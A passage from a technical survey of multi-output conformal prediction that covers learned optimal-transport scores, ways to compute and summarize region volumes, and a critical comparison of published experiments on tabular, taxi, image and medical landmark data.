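3. Estimate V(M) and change M to reduce it. The gradient has to include the effect of M on the fitted map as well as its direct effect.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then fix M.
5. On fresh calibration data, apply the candidate-by-candidate assignment with c_M in place of squared distance.

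The last step uses the learned M but not the neural network. If the network approximates the map badly, the choice of M may be poor and the region too large, but marginal coverage still holds.

#### The elliptical example

Zhang and colleagues derive the best M for residuals with an elliptical distribution. Their density depends only on

r(s) = ‖Σ^(−1/2)(s − m)‖,

and never increases with r. Here m is the centre and Σ describes the shape, like a covariance matrix. The smallest region is an ellipsoid, and the following map produces it:

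T(s) = F(r(s)) · Σ^(−1/2)(s − m) / r(s),

where F is the distribution function of r. The map makes the cloud of residuals round and then rescales distances from the centre so that they are uniform between 0 and 1. It is the optimal transport map when M is proportional to Σ^(−1/2), but in general not when the cost is squared Euclidean distance.

The earlier taxi errors have standard deviations of 2 km along a main road and 0.5 km across it, so Σ has diagonal entries 4 and 0.25, and Σ^(−1/2) has diagonal entries 0.5 and 2. Its determinant is already 1, so it is the best M. A displacement across the road counts four times as much as an equal displacement along it.

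M rescales the reference ball as well as the residuals, so the answer is not Σ^(−1), the matrix in the Mahalanobis distance. That matrix would make the residuals round but stretch the ball. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, Σ^(−1/2) came closer to the ideal ellipsoid than Σ^(−1) or the identity matrix.

For Gaussian errors, a standard Gaussian reference would work just as well. The optimal map is then linear for every M and the rank is always the Mahalanobis distance, so the choice of M has no effect and squared Euclidean distance already gives the smallest region. Learning M is more useful when the errors do not match a standard reference. In simulations with star-shaped and clover-shaped errors, its advantage over squared Euclidean distance grew as the shapes became more elongated. But no choice of M can remove the bridge between two modes if the map from the ball to the residuals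 is continuous.

The method can also minimize a quantity other than volume. For a particular decision, a company could penalize the inclusion of some outputs more than others and choose M to reduce the region's total penalty.

#### A separate matrix for each input

In an individualized version, M and the transport map vary with the input. Zhang and colleagues fit them giving more weight to estimation examples with similar inputs. They then fit a map from residuals to reference points, use the length of the mapped residual as the score and calibrate in the usual way. Fitting a map for every input would be too slow, so they fit maps only at a few anchor inputs, and each new input uses the map of the nearest anchor.

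### Finite-sample and asymptotic guarantees

All these transport methods have marginal coverage at any sample size, even if the map is inaccurate. The split methods require a map fitted on separate data, and Zhang and colleagues' full-conformal method requires M to be fitted on separate data too.

The conditional coverage results are only asymptotic. Thurin and colleagues prove one for a version of their method that computes a separate map from the k calibration examples nearest to each input. Coverage approaches the target for almost every input as k and the number of examples available for fitting maps both grow, provided k grows more slowly. The proof assumes that examples are independent and that the possible errors for each input form a convex set, which rules out two modes with strictly empty space between them. *CONTRA* suggests that conditional coverage will be approximately correct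 if the latent distribution barely depends on the input, but leaves a full analysis to later work.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their individualized regions approach the correct conditional coverage if the estimated ranks converge to those of the ideal map. This assumption is strong because estimating the map is the hard part. It generally fails with a fixed number of anchors, since inputs between anchors keep using a map fitted for a different input. The number of anchors would therefore have to grow with the data. In the simulations, adding anchors substantially improved the measures of local coverage.

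The results on volume are asymptotic too. As the data grow, the learned M approaches the best matrix, and the probability that a new output lies in the estimated region or the ideal region but not both falls to zero. The proofs require bounded residuals, fitted maps that become accurate in the limit, and one matrix that is clearly better than the rest. The ideal region is the smallest the method can produce by changing M, but it may still be larger than the highest-density region if the distribution is not elliptical.

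## How the volume of a region is computed and compared

To compare two methods by size, a researcher computes the volume of each method's region for each test input, then reduces those volumes to one figure per method. How either step is done can change which method appears to have the smaller regions.

### Regions with an exact volume

The volume of a box can be computed exactly as the product of its side lengths. In a quantile-regression box, a negative threshold can move an interval's lower end above its upper end, which makes that side length negative. The region is then empty and has volume zero, even though multiplying two negative side lengths would give a positive number.

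The volumes of ellipsoids and p-norm balls have the formulas given earlier. The volume of a union of simple shapes is easy to compute by adding their volumes only if the shapes do not overlap. The volume usually has no formula when the region is the level set of a learned density, a kernel region or the image of a ball under a flow.

Zonotopes have an exact formula, but it can be very slow. With d outputs and m generators g₁, …, gₘ, the volume is

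V = 2^d · Σ |det(gᵢ₁, …, gᵢ_d)|,

where the sum runs over every way of choosing d of the m generators. Each term is the volume of one slanted block, and together the blocks fill the zonotope exactly. In the plane, the generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give three pairs, each with a determinant of 1 or −1. The area of the hexagon is therefore 4 × 3 = 12.

The number of terms grows very quickly. With 32 generators in 16 dimensions, there are about 601 million determinants, which take more than a trillion arithmetic operations to compute. With 64 generators in 32 dimensions, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ determinants. If the generators vary with the input, the determinants must be recomputed for each test example.

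The volumes of some zonotopes take less computation. If calibration multiplies every generator by the same factor t, the volume is multiplied by t^d, so one evaluation of the sum is enough for all thresholds. *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models* (2025), which uses zonotopes as prediction sets, notes that the Cartesian product of two zonotopes is a zonotope. Its volume is the product of the two volumes. If 16 outputs split into two blocks of eight, with 16 generators per block, the calculation needs only 25,740 determinants.

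When researchers don't compute a zonotope's exact volume, they use a proxy, such as the side lengths of the smallest axis-aligned box around it. The side for output i has length 2(|gᵢ₁| + … + |gᵢₘ|), where gᵢⱼ is the i-th entry of generator j. For 32 generators in 16 dimensions, computing all the sides means adding up 512 numbers. However, the side lengths are the same whether the zonotope fills the box or is only a thin diagonal sliver inside it.

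### Uniform sampling in a bounding box

For regions without a formula, the simplest estimator needs only a way to check whether a point lies inside.

1. Find a box that contains the whole region.
2. Draw K points uniformly from the box.
3. Multiply the box's volume by the share of points that fall inside the region.

If the region fills a fraction p of the box, the standard error of the estimate from K sampled points, relative to the true volume, is √((1−p)/(pK)). A disc fills 79% of its bounding square, so 10,000 points give an error of about 0.5%. A ball in ten dimensions fills 0.25% of its bounding cube, so about 25 of 10,000 points land inside and the error is 20%. In 16 dimensions, the ball fills less than four millionths of the cube, so usually none of the 10,000 points land inside and the estimated volume is zero.

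Tilted shapes fill less of their bounding box than axis-aligned ones. With two outputs and a correlation of 0.9, an ellipse fills 34% of its bounding rectangle.

Yang and colleagues estimate the volumes of their ellipsoid unions by random sampling. They acknowledge that this method works poorly in high dimensions, which is why they reduced their rainfall maps to a few numbers. The problem affects only researchers who want to measure a region, since users can check whether an output lies inside it without knowing its volume.

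For a union of L equal balls, such as a PCP region, sampling from the balls themselves works better, because every draw lands inside the region, whatever the number of outputs. One picks a ball at random, draws a uniform point inside it, and counts the number N of balls that contain the point. The volume of the union equals the volume of one ball multiplied by L and by the average of 1/N.

### Importance sampling from the predicted density

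Dheur and colleagues use the base model itself to decide where to sample.

1. Draw K outputs from the predicted density f̂(y | x).
2. Give each output inside the region the weight 1/f̂(y | x), and each output outside it the weight zero.
3. Average the K weights.

The result is correct on average because the expected weight is the integral of f̂ · (1/f̂) over the region, which is the integral of 1, or the volume. Suppose the predicted distribution is a standard Gaussian and the region is the interval from −1.645 to 1.645, which has length 3.29. Draws at 0, 1.5, and 2 get weights of 2.51, 7.72, and 0, which average 3.41.

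The base model must provide a density as well as samples. The draws must also be separate from those used to build the region. Reusing the centres of PCP's balls, for example, would put every draw inside the region and make the estimate too large.

Dheur and colleagues also analyse the variance of this estimator. Let W = 1/f̂(Ŷ | x) for a random draw Ŷ, and let ρ be the probability that the draw lies in the region. They give the variance as

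(1/K) · (ρ Var[W] + ρ(1−ρ) E[W]²).

As written, the mean and variance of W cover all draws, including those outside the region. But E[W] over all draws is the integral of 1 over the whole output space, which is infinite for a Gaussian or any other density with unbounded support. The law of total variance, which they use in the derivation, requires the mean and variance of W among the draws inside the region. The mean is then V/ρ, where V is the volume of the region R, and the expression simplifies to

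(1/K) · (∫_R dy / f̂(y | x) − V²).

This is finite for a bounded region on which the density stays above some positive value.

Dheur and colleagues conclude that the variance does not depend directly on the number of outputs. Under the corrected formula, this roughly holds for relative errors in a favourable case. The table shows the relative standard error with 10,000 draws when the predicted distribution is a standard Gaussian and the region is its 90% ball.

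| Outputs | Uniform sampling in the bounding cube | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 530% | 2.2% |

Dheur and colleagues tested the estimator on the same kind of example, at 80% coverage and with up to 100 draws, and found that it stayed close to the true volume. However, they plotted the logarithm of the volume, which makes moderate errors hard to see. With 100 draws, the errors are ten times those in the table, or about 18% for ten outputs at 90% coverage. An error of that size changes the natural logarithm of the volume, which is about 14.8, by less than 0.2.

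The estimator is much less accurate when the model is overconfident. For example, if a network with two outputs predicts half the true standard deviation and calibration enlarges the disc to compensate, the relative standard error with 100 draws is about 108%. The outer half of the disc's area has a predicted probability of only 1%, so in 37% of cases no draw lands there. The estimate is correct on average only because a few rare draws have very large weights. Most estimates are too low, so an overconfident model's regions look smaller than they are. Sampling from a wider distribution, and dividing by its density instead, would reduce this error.

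### Change of variables through a flow

If the region is the image of a ball under a normalizing flow, its volume can be computed from the flow. The flow scales small volumes near a latent point z by a factor of |det J(z)|, where J(z) is the matrix of the flow's derivatives at z. *CONTRA* therefore proposes the following estimator.

1. Draw B points uniformly from the calibrated latent ball.
2. Compute |det J(z)| at each point.
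3. Average these values and multiply by the volume of the ball, which has an exact formula.

To draw a uniform point from a ball of radius r in d dimensions, one can choose a random direction and a distance of r · u^(1/d), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. This method uses every draw, and the determinants take little compute for most flows.

The accuracy of the volume estimate depends on how much the determinant varies within the ball. If the flow is linear, the determinant is constant and a single draw gives the exact volume. If each output is the exponential of a Gaussian variable with a standard deviation of 0.5, the determinant varies considerably, and 100 draws at 90% coverage give a relative standard error of about 7% for two outputs and 25% for ten. An inaccurate flow does not bias the estimate, because the region is defined as the image of the ball under the fitted flow.

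This estimator works only for regions that are images of a simple latent set. Zhang and colleagues use a similar integral to choose their transport cost, but their full-conformal region is a union of polyhedra, so its volume needs a separate calculation.

### Summarizing the volumes over a test set

The ranking of methods by region volume can depend on how the volumes are summarized across test inputs. If method A's regions have volumes of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 100 for five inputs, and method B's regions all have a volume of 5, then A has the smaller median (1 versus 5) but B has the smaller mean (5 versus 20.8).

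| Summary | A | B | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean volume | 20.8 | 5 | B |
| Median volume | 1 | 5 | A |
| Exponential of the mean logarithm | 2.5 | 5 | A |
| Mean root volume, 2 outputs | 2.80 | 2.24 | B |
| Mean root volume, 10 outputs | 1.12 | 1.17 | A |

Dheur and colleagues report both the mean and median volume because a few very uncertain inputs can produce regions large enough to dominate the mean. The median is unaffected by how large those regions are. On scm20d, a dataset with 16 outputs, C-HDR had a median volume of 42, compared with 233 for DR-CP, but its mean volume was 5.3 billion, compared with about 6,400 for DR-CP. The methods differed much less on taxi drop-offs, where both had a median of 2.62 and the means were 3.21 for C-HDR and 2.67 for DR-CP.

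Mean volume favours DR-CP by design, because its single density cut-off minimizes that mean. This puts hard inputs at a disadvantage, which a later section examines. The median would not change even if a method's largest regions became a million times larger. A large gap between the mean and the median means that region sizes are very uneven.

Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so when log-volumes are averaged, halving a small region counts as much as halving a large one. However, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single empty region, which DR-CP can produce, makes the average meaningless. Sampling error also matters more, because even if the volume estimates are correct on average, their logarithms are too low on average, and an estimate of zero has no finite logarithm.

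Root volume makes results with many outputs easier to read. Cutting every side of a region by 5% reduces its volume by about 10% with two outputs and by about 56% with 16, since 0.95¹⁶ is about 0.44, but it reduces the root volume by 5% in both cases. The copula boxes compared earlier on scm20d differ 130-fold in median volume, which corresponds to sides about 26% shorter.

A root volume is a typical side length only in a loose sense. A rectangle measuring 1 by 100 has the same root volume as a square with sides of 10, so a region with a moderate root volume can still have one very wide interval. For round shapes, the root volume is smaller than the width. A ball of radius 1 in 16 dimensions is 2 units wide in every direction, but its root volume is 0.91. The table above reports the mean of the root volumes, which gives large regions less influence than the root of the mean volume does.

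### Units, normalization and ranks

Volume is measured in the product of the outputs' units, such as kilometres times seconds. Changing kilometres to metres in this example multiplies every volume by 1,000. The ratio between the volumes of two fixed regions stays the same, but absolute volumes are not comparable across datasets or across papers that scale the outputs differently.

On the taxi data, *CONTRA* reports an average volume of 0.0087 for its method, and Dheur and colleagues report 6.51 for L-CP, which uses the same score. The experiments differed in other ways, but most of this 750-fold gap probably comes from the units. *CONTRA*'s figure appears to be in square degrees of longitude and latitude, and would equal about 80 square kilometres in New York.

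A nonlinear rescaling can reverse the ranking of regions by size. The interval from 1 to 2 is half as long as the interval from 10 to 12. After taking natural logarithms, their lengths are 0.69 and 0.18, so the first is almost four times as long. This matters for outputs such as prices or river flows, which researchers often model on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale should reflect which errors matter to the user.

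To compare methods across datasets, researchers often normalize the volumes. In some plots, Dheur and colleagues rescale the median volumes so that the smallest on each dataset becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. With only two methods, a 1% difference then looks the same as a thousandfold difference. Adding a method with a much larger volume pushes all the others close to 0.

Dividing each volume by that of the best method preserves the ratios and removes the units, but ordinary averages of ratios can mislead. If method A's volume is ten times method B's on one dataset and a tenth of it on another, the average ratio of A to B is 5.05, and so is the average ratio of B to A. Each method's regions therefore appear about five times as large as the other's. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios gives zero, which correctly indicates a tie.

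Dheur and colleagues also rank the methods on each dataset and test whether the differences in rank are statistically significant. Units and extreme volumes don't affect the ranks, but the ranks don't show how large each difference is. When two methods are compared on 13 datasets, one whose regions are 1% smaller on seven datasets ranks ahead overall of one whose regions are a thousand times smaller on the other six.

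### Comparing at equal coverage

Even a small difference in coverage can distort a comparison of volumes. For Gaussian errors, raising coverage from 88% to 90% increases the volume of the smallest region by about 9% with two outputs and 30% with 16. A method that falls two percentage points short of the target coverage can therefore appear much more efficient when there are many outputs.

*CONTRA* reports coverage next to every volume, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. On the energy dataset, which has only 154 calibration examples, the methods covered between 84% and 88% of test outputs, below the 90% target. PCP had the smallest average volume, at 16.4, and the highest coverage, so lower coverage does not explain its smaller volume. Among the larger regions, an ellipsoid method had a volume of 26.0 at 85% coverage and a box method had 25.4 at 84%, so the box's small advantage could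 disappear at equal coverage.

Using the same data splits for every method, as Zhang and colleagues do, removes some of the noise from the comparison. An evaluator can also adjust each method's threshold until all the methods reach the same coverage on the test set, then compare their volumes. These thresholds have no conformal guarantee, because they depend on the test outputs, but they serve only to measure efficiency.

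### Distance from the ideal region

Volume doesn't show whether a region is in the right place. In simulations, where the true distribution is known, researchers can compare the region C with the highest-density region C* directly. The symmetric difference is the volume of everything that lies in one of the two regions but not in both:

vol(C∖C*) + vol(C*∖C).

For two independent Gaussian errors with unit variance, the 90% square has only 5% more area than the 90% disc. However, the square's corners lie outside the disc and parts of the disc extend past the square's sides, so the area covered by exactly one of the two shapes (their symmetric difference) is 2.6, or 18% of the disc's area.

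In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with one error distribution for all inputs, their learned transport cost gave the smallest volume and the smallest symmetric difference from the ideal region. Its advantage grew on elongated shapes, most clearly in the symmetric difference. With real data the ideal region is unknown, so the symmetric difference can only be bounded theoretically. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (Laplante, 2026) derives bounds on both quantities for a method that adjusts an existing score to each input.

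### Simple descriptions and better decisions

*CONTRA* notes that no universal criterion exists for comparing regions with the same guarantee. It treats smooth boundaries, connectedness and small volume as desirable. Two similar outputs are more likely to be both inside or both outside a region if it is smooth and connected. Laplante points out that density-based regions are often small but may have no simple description, especially with many outputs.

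Yang and colleagues define structural complexity as the number of convex pieces in a region, which is 30 for a PCP region with 30 samples and 1 for a single ellipsoid. This number matters when a user searches the region for the worst possible outcome. If searching each piece is a convex optimization problem, the total time grows in proportion to the number of pieces.

However, the count depends on how the method builds the region as well as on the region's shape. Thirty heavily overlapping balls can form a nearly round region and still count as 30. A smooth, curved flow region is a single connected piece, but it may not be a union of finitely many convex sets, in which case it has no finite complexity by this definition.

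A user who has a particular decision to make can measure the region by its effect on that decision. Zhang and colleagues define a loss ℓ(z, y) for taking decision z when the true output is y, and add it up over the region:

L(z, C) = ∫_C ℓ(z, y) dy.

The user chooses the z that minimizes this integral, and the minimum is the region's score. If the loss is always 1, the score is the volume.

Suppose the taxi company must choose a waiting place for one car, and the loss is half the squared distance to the drop-off point. The best place is the region's centre of gravity. A single disc of 29 square kilometres has a score of about 67. Two equal discs with the same total area, 20 km apart, have a score of about 1,480, because the car has to wait between them. The single disc is therefore about 22 times better for this decision, even though the two regions have the same volume.

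The integral gives every output in the region equal weight, however improbable it is. A cautious user might instead want to limit the largest loss anywhere in the region. Zhang and colleagues cover this case with a smoothed version,

τ log ∫_C exp(ℓ(z, y)/τ) dy,

which approaches the largest loss as τ falls to zero. In the taxi example, the farthest drop-off point is then about 3 km from the car for the single disc and 12 km for the pair. A long, narrow arm would add almost nothing to the volume of a region, but it could greatly increase this worst-case loss.

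## Whether flexible shapes give smaller regions in experiments

Flexible regions are smaller than simple shapes if the network has learned the outputs' distribution well, but they can be larger if it has not. Only experiments can show which is more common. Dheur and colleagues compared learned regions with boxes, and Zhang and colleagues compared transport regions with ellipsoids and norm balls.

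### Boxes and learned regions on tabular data

Dheur and colleagues tested nine methods on 13 tabular datasets with 7,207 to 50,000 examples and 2 to 16 outputs. In each of ten runs per dataset, they set aside 2,048 examples for calibration and split the rest into 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. The target coverage was 80%. Their main base model was a normalizing flow, which all nine methods used. The methods that build boxes estimated each output's quantiles from random samples of the flow. Because the methods share a model, differences in volume come from how each one builds its region, not from the quality of its network.

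The average ranks below are based on the reported volumes, with rank 1 for the smallest. The median column covers all 13 datasets. The mean column covers only the nine with two or four outputs, because a few enormous regions dominate the means on the other four datasets.

| Method | Region | Rank by median volume | Rank by mean volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-HDR | Density level set, cut-off varies with input | 1.5 | 5.2 |
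| DR-CP | Density level set, one cut-off | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| C-PCP | Balls around samples, radius varies with input | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| L-CP | Image of a latent ball | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| HD-PCP | Balls around the densest samples | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| M-CP | Box | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| CopulaCPTS | Box | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| ST-DQR | Balls around points from a latent region | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| PCP | Balls around samples, one radius | 7.8 | 4.4 |

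C-HDR had a smaller median volume than the M-CP box on all 13 datasets. The box was 1.8 times as large on the median dataset. It was 7% larger on calcofi, a set of ocean measurements, and 11 times as large on a dataset of blog posts.

Flexibility alone did not produce this gain. PCP and L-CP can both follow curved distributions and used the same flow, but PCP's median volume was larger than the box's on ten datasets and L-CP's was larger on seven. PCP's region includes balls around unlikely samples, which add volume, and L-CP's region must be connected.

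The ranking changes considerably when methods are compared by mean instead of median volume. DR-CP had the smallest mean on 12 of 13 datasets, as the theory predicts for a single density cut-off, and it beat the M-CP box on all 13. C-HDR, the best method by median, had a larger mean than the box on eight. Its regions grow on uncertain inputs, and they become extremely large when there are many outputs. On scm1d, which has 16 outputs, the mean volume was 43 for HD-PCP, 78 for DR-CP, 237,000 for the M-CP box and 273 million for C-HDR.

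Several of the 13 datasets are also closely related. The rf1 and rf2 datasets are versions of the same river-flow data, and each method has the same median volume on both. Three datasets are panels of one medical-expenditure survey, and two come from the same supply-chain simulation. C-HDR had a smaller median volume than L-CP on 12 datasets and than C-PCP on 11, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

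The results do not depend on the flow. Dheur and colleagues repeated the tests with a random forest that estimates the whole output distribution and with a neural network that predicts a mixture of ten Gaussians. C-HDR again tended to have the smallest median volume. L-CP and ST-DQR could not be included in these tests because they need a latent space, which neither model has.

### The cost in computing time

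Methods that draw samples for every input typically took 100 to 200 times as long to calibrate and test as those that do not. On the households dataset, which has four outputs, L-CP took 0.10 seconds, DR-CP 0.23, C-HDR 6.1 and C-PCP 11.2. C-HDR, which gave the smallest median volume, therefore took about 27 times as long as DR-CP, which gave the smallest mean volume. Eleven seconds matters little for a one-off calibration, but the same ratio could matter for a large model or a system that must respond immediately.

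Dheur and colleagues describe the boxes as the fastest method, but they leave out the time spent sampling the boxes' quantiles from the flow. In their detailed results, which appear to include this time, the M-CP box takes 5.7 seconds on the households dataset. A network trained to predict quantiles directly would not need the sampling.

### Images with 3,072 outputs

Dheur and colleagues also ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The input was the class, and the output was the whole image, 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. They trained a flow called Glow on 50,000 images and calibrated eight methods at 90% coverage on 1,500 more.

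They report the logarithm of the volume because the mean volume was too large for the computer to represent. As root volumes, on a colour scale from 0 to 1, the medians are 0.066 for C-HDR, 0.067 for DR-CP, and between 0.096 and 0.100 for the other six methods. The typical side of a C-HDR region is therefore about a third shorter than that of the box.

The other six methods may have similar figures because of the volume estimator, not because their regions are similar in size. The importance-sampling estimator misses any part of a region where no samples land. For a standard Gaussian with 3,072 outputs, the 90% cube has a log-volume of about 6,500, but an estimate from 100 draws is typically about 4,450, close to the 90% ball's true log-volume of 4,400. The box and the unions of balls could therefore be much larger than reported, and if so, the experiment understates the advantage of density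 level sets.

The problem occurs even with 16 outputs. For the 80% cube around a standard Gaussian of that dimension, a volume estimate from 100 draws has a relative standard error of more than 5,000%, and nearly every estimate is far too low. If the box volumes on the tabular data were estimated this way rather than computed with the exact formula, the boxes with 16 outputs probably look too small as well.

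### Transport regions, ellipsoids and norm balls

Zhang and colleagues first ran simulations in which they knew the ideal region. They ran each one 100 times, with one input, two outputs, 1,000 training examples, 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% coverage target. In three simulations, the errors had the same distribution for every input, shaped like a five-pointed star, a four-lobed clover or a lopsided shape with longer tails. Their transport method with a learned cost came closest to the ideal region in all three.

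They then stretched the star and clover until one axis was ten times as long as the other, keeping the area the same. The learned cost's advantage over squared distance was small at an aspect ratio of 2 and grew with further stretching. Both transport methods can produce nonconvex regions, so this comparison isolates the value of the learned cost rather than of flexibility in general.

In three other simulations, the error distribution changed with the input. In one of them, the distribution had four peaks whose probabilities, positions and widths all varied. The localized version of the transport method, which fits a separate map at each of 15 anchor inputs, gave the regions with the smallest volume in all three. It was compared with ellipses with a predicted covariance, norm balls with a predicted matrix, and discs whose radius depended on nearby calibration examples. None of the regions,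 including the transport regions, can split into separate pieces. The study does not include a density level set, which would be the natural choice for four separated peaks.

The tests on real data used 100 random splits of five datasets. All methods had average coverage between 90% and 92%. The table gives root volumes.

| Dataset | Outputs | Ellipsoid, one covariance | Norm ball, varies with input | Ball, local threshold | Localized transport |
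|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2 | 1.474 | 1.337 | 1.867 | 1.107 |
| Bias | 2 | 2.159 | 2.177 | 2.149 | 1.779 |
| Taxi | 2 | 3.462 | 3.492 | 3.563 | 2.703 |
| rf1 | 8 | 1.720 | 1.286 | 2.088 | 1.309 |
| scm1d | 16 | 2.025 | 4.266 | 2.878 | 1.759 |

On scm1d, localized transport gives a root volume 13% below the ellipsoid's. With 16 outputs, this makes the ellipsoid's volume (2.025/1.759)¹⁶, or about 9.5, times as large. On the taxi data, localized transport's root volume is 22% smaller, but with only two outputs the ellipsoid's area is 1.6 times as large.

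The norm balls' narrow win on rf1 is effectively a tie, because the gap is 0.023 and the standard error of their average is 0.062. On scm1d, their result on a typical split may have been much better than their poor average. The standard error of 0.616 over 100 splits implies a standard deviation of about 6.2, which is larger than the average, so a few splits must have produced enormous regions.

Such failures are plausible because the norm-ball method's network had only 980 examples from which to learn a 16-by-16 matrix for each input. The method also could not train the predictor and shape together, because the point predictor was a fixed ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues, who developed the method, included joint training in their experiments, where the norm balls were usually the smallest regions.

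Tuning may also have favoured the transport method. Zhang and colleagues chose its number of anchors and the width of its local neighbourhoods separately for each dataset, using pilot runs with different random seeds, but the norm balls used the same network size and training schedule on all five datasets.

Using ridge regression also limits how far these results apply to neural networks. The regression received at most eight summary variables per example and could leave curved patterns in the residuals that a flexible region can exploit. Results from Braun, Berta and colleagues show how much the predictor matters. For ellipsoids with one covariance matrix, they found a root volume of 3.45 on the taxi data, almost the same as the 3.46 here, which suggests that the two studies scaled the outputs in the same way. On rf1, however, they found 0.60, while Zhang and colleagues found 1.72. Because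 rf1 has eight outputs, the volumes differ by a factor of more than 4,000 for the same kind of region. No change of shape in the table has a comparable effect on rf1.

Both studies measured volume after transforming each output to have a roughly Gaussian distribution. Because this transformation is nonlinear, the rankings could differ in the original units.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the version of their method that minimizes a decision loss. In a simulation with Gaussian errors and a nearly worst-case loss, this version had the lowest loss of four methods but a larger region. A user with such a loss who compared the methods only by volume would choose the wrong one.

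### The dispute over latent-space regions

*CONTRA* reports that mapping a latent ball through a flow gives smaller regions than methods restricted to boxes or ellipsoids. Dheur and colleagues, who independently developed the same score and call it L-CP, conclude that its regions are small but no smaller than those of density-based methods. These findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. In its taxi example, *CONTRA* compares latent-space regions with two kinds of ellipse, three kinds of box and unions of balls, but not with calibrated density level sets.

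Density level sets also have an advantage in theory, because a level set is the smallest region with a given probability under the model. With the same flow, the image of a latent ball can be smaller than a level set only if, after calibration, it covers the target share of true outputs with a lower model probability than the level set needs. This may have happened on scm1d, where the median volume was 0.197 for L-CP, which uses latent balls, and 0.239 for C-HDR, which uses level sets.

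The studies conflict on whether latent-space regions are smaller than boxes. For taxi drop-offs, *CONTRA* shows large boxes and ellipses but much smaller latent-space regions, which are similar in area to the unions of balls. In the tests by Dheur and colleagues, the latent-space method L-CP had the largest regions of all nine methods on the taxi data. Its median area was 4.94, compared with 4.26 for the M-CP box and 2.62 for both density methods.

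Several differences in design could explain this:

- **The flow.** *CONTRA* uses realNVP, a flow made of coupling layers. Dheur and colleagues use a flow that is the gradient of a convex function, which makes L-CP a form of optimal transport. The two flows may place different amounts of volume between popular destinations.
- **The data.** The taxi example in *CONTRA* has 3,600 training trips and 1,200 calibration trips, and the pickup point is the input. The other study has about 26,000 training trips and four input variables.
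- **The coverage level.** The targets are 90% and 80%. At 80%, a box may be able to leave out a distant airport that it must include at 90%.
- **The boxes.** M-CP calibrates all outputs jointly, whereas at least one box method in *CONTRA* uses the more wasteful Bonferroni correction.
- **The volume.** The studies use different volume estimators, and Dheur and colleagues report medians as well as means.

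The use of means and medians alone cannot explain the conflict, because L-CP also had the largest mean area on the taxi data, 6.51 compared with 5.68 for the M-CP box. An experiment could show which of the other differences matters by calibrating both scores and both kinds of box on each of the two flows, with the same trips and at both coverage levels.

### Locating anatomical landmarks

In medical imaging, the size of a region can have a direct meaning. *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification for 2D/3D Anatomical Landmark Localization Using Multi-Output Conformal Prediction* (Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that locate a particular anatomical point in a scan, using two coordinates in a flat image and three in a volumetric one. The coordinates all share a unit, and if the pixel spacing is known, the region's area or volume can be given in square or cubic millimetres.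 A clinician can then judge whether the region is small enough for a measurement.

Many landmark networks produce a heatmap that scores each pixel by how likely it is to contain the landmark. Jonkers and colleagues propose two methods that treat finding the landmark as classification over small cells of the image. The resulting regions can be nonconvex, so they can follow an edge along which the landmark's exact position is ambiguous. Such ambiguity is common, since experts often disagree about where a landmark is.

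Jonkers and colleagues report that their methods consistently outperformed existing multi-output conformal methods in validity and efficiency on several two- and three-dimensional datasets. The efficiency result supports flexible shapes in a setting that suits them well, because there are only two or three outputs and the network can represent their distribution on a grid. The validity result is harder to interpret, because every conformal method compared should have the same marginal coverage guarantee. Differences in measured coverage could come from finite samples or from methods that cover more often than necessary, such as Bonferroni boxes.

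The study treats each landmark separately, so it does not test whether flexible regions remain small when they must cover many landmarks jointly. Twenty landmarks, for example, would mean 40 outputs in two dimensions or 60 in three. A grid with 100 cells per coordinate has a million cells for one landmark in three dimensions and 10¹² for two landmarks.

### A protocol that would settle the matter

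Dheur and colleagues hold the network fixed, so they can separate the effect of the region's shape from that of the network, but they test no ellipsoids. Zhang and colleagues test ellipsoids and norm balls on the same residuals, but no density level sets. Neither study therefore compares an ellipsoid with a predicted covariance against a density level set, which is the most important comparison for a user with a neural network.

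A fair test would give every method the same network, the same examples for fitting its shape, the same calibration set and the same tuning budget. It would repeat the comparison with a stronger and a weaker network, since the rf1 results suggest the predictor can matter more than the shape. The datasets should come from different sources, and some should have clearly separated modes.

Formulas give the exact volumes of boxes and ellipsoids, so sampling is unnecessary for them. For other regions, the samples should come from a distribution wide enough to reach the whole region. The report should give mean and median root volumes at equal coverage, with the ratio between methods on each dataset.

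The test should also vary the amount of training data, because a full density is harder to learn than a covariance matrix, and the ellipsoid may well be smaller when data are scarce. It would then show how many training examples it takes for a density level set to become the smaller region, and how quickly that number grows with the number of outputs.

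## Small average volume against even coverage across inputs

Suppose a network handles two equally common types of input. For an easy input, the true output is uniformly distributed over a region of area 1, and for a hard input, over a region of area 100. Covering 90% of the outputs of each type requires regions of area 0.9 and 90, which average 45.45. Covering all the easy outputs and 80% of the hard ones requires areas of 1 and 80, which average 40.5. Marginal coverage is 90% in both cases, but the second misses 20% of the hard outputs, twice the stated error rate of 10%.

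Moving one percentage point of coverage from hard inputs to easy ones reduces the area by 1 on each hard input and increases it by 0.01 on each easy one. Minimizing average volume therefore means covering all the easy outputs before any hard ones. If hard inputs are rare, the solution with the smallest average volume may not cover them at all. With 10% hard inputs, a method can reach 90% marginal coverage by covering every easy output and returning an empty region for every hard input. The average area is then 0.9, compared with 9.81 when easy and hard inputs both have 90% coverage.

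In the same example, even coverage can give a smaller median area. If 60% of inputs are easy, the median region belongs to an easy input, and its area is 0.9 with even coverage but 1 when the average is as small as possible. The mean area is larger with even coverage, at 36.5 compared with 30.6. This difference between median and mean may explain much of the earlier pattern on tabular data, where C-HDR tended to have the smallest median volume and DR-CP the smallest mean.

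### Scores that keep coverage even

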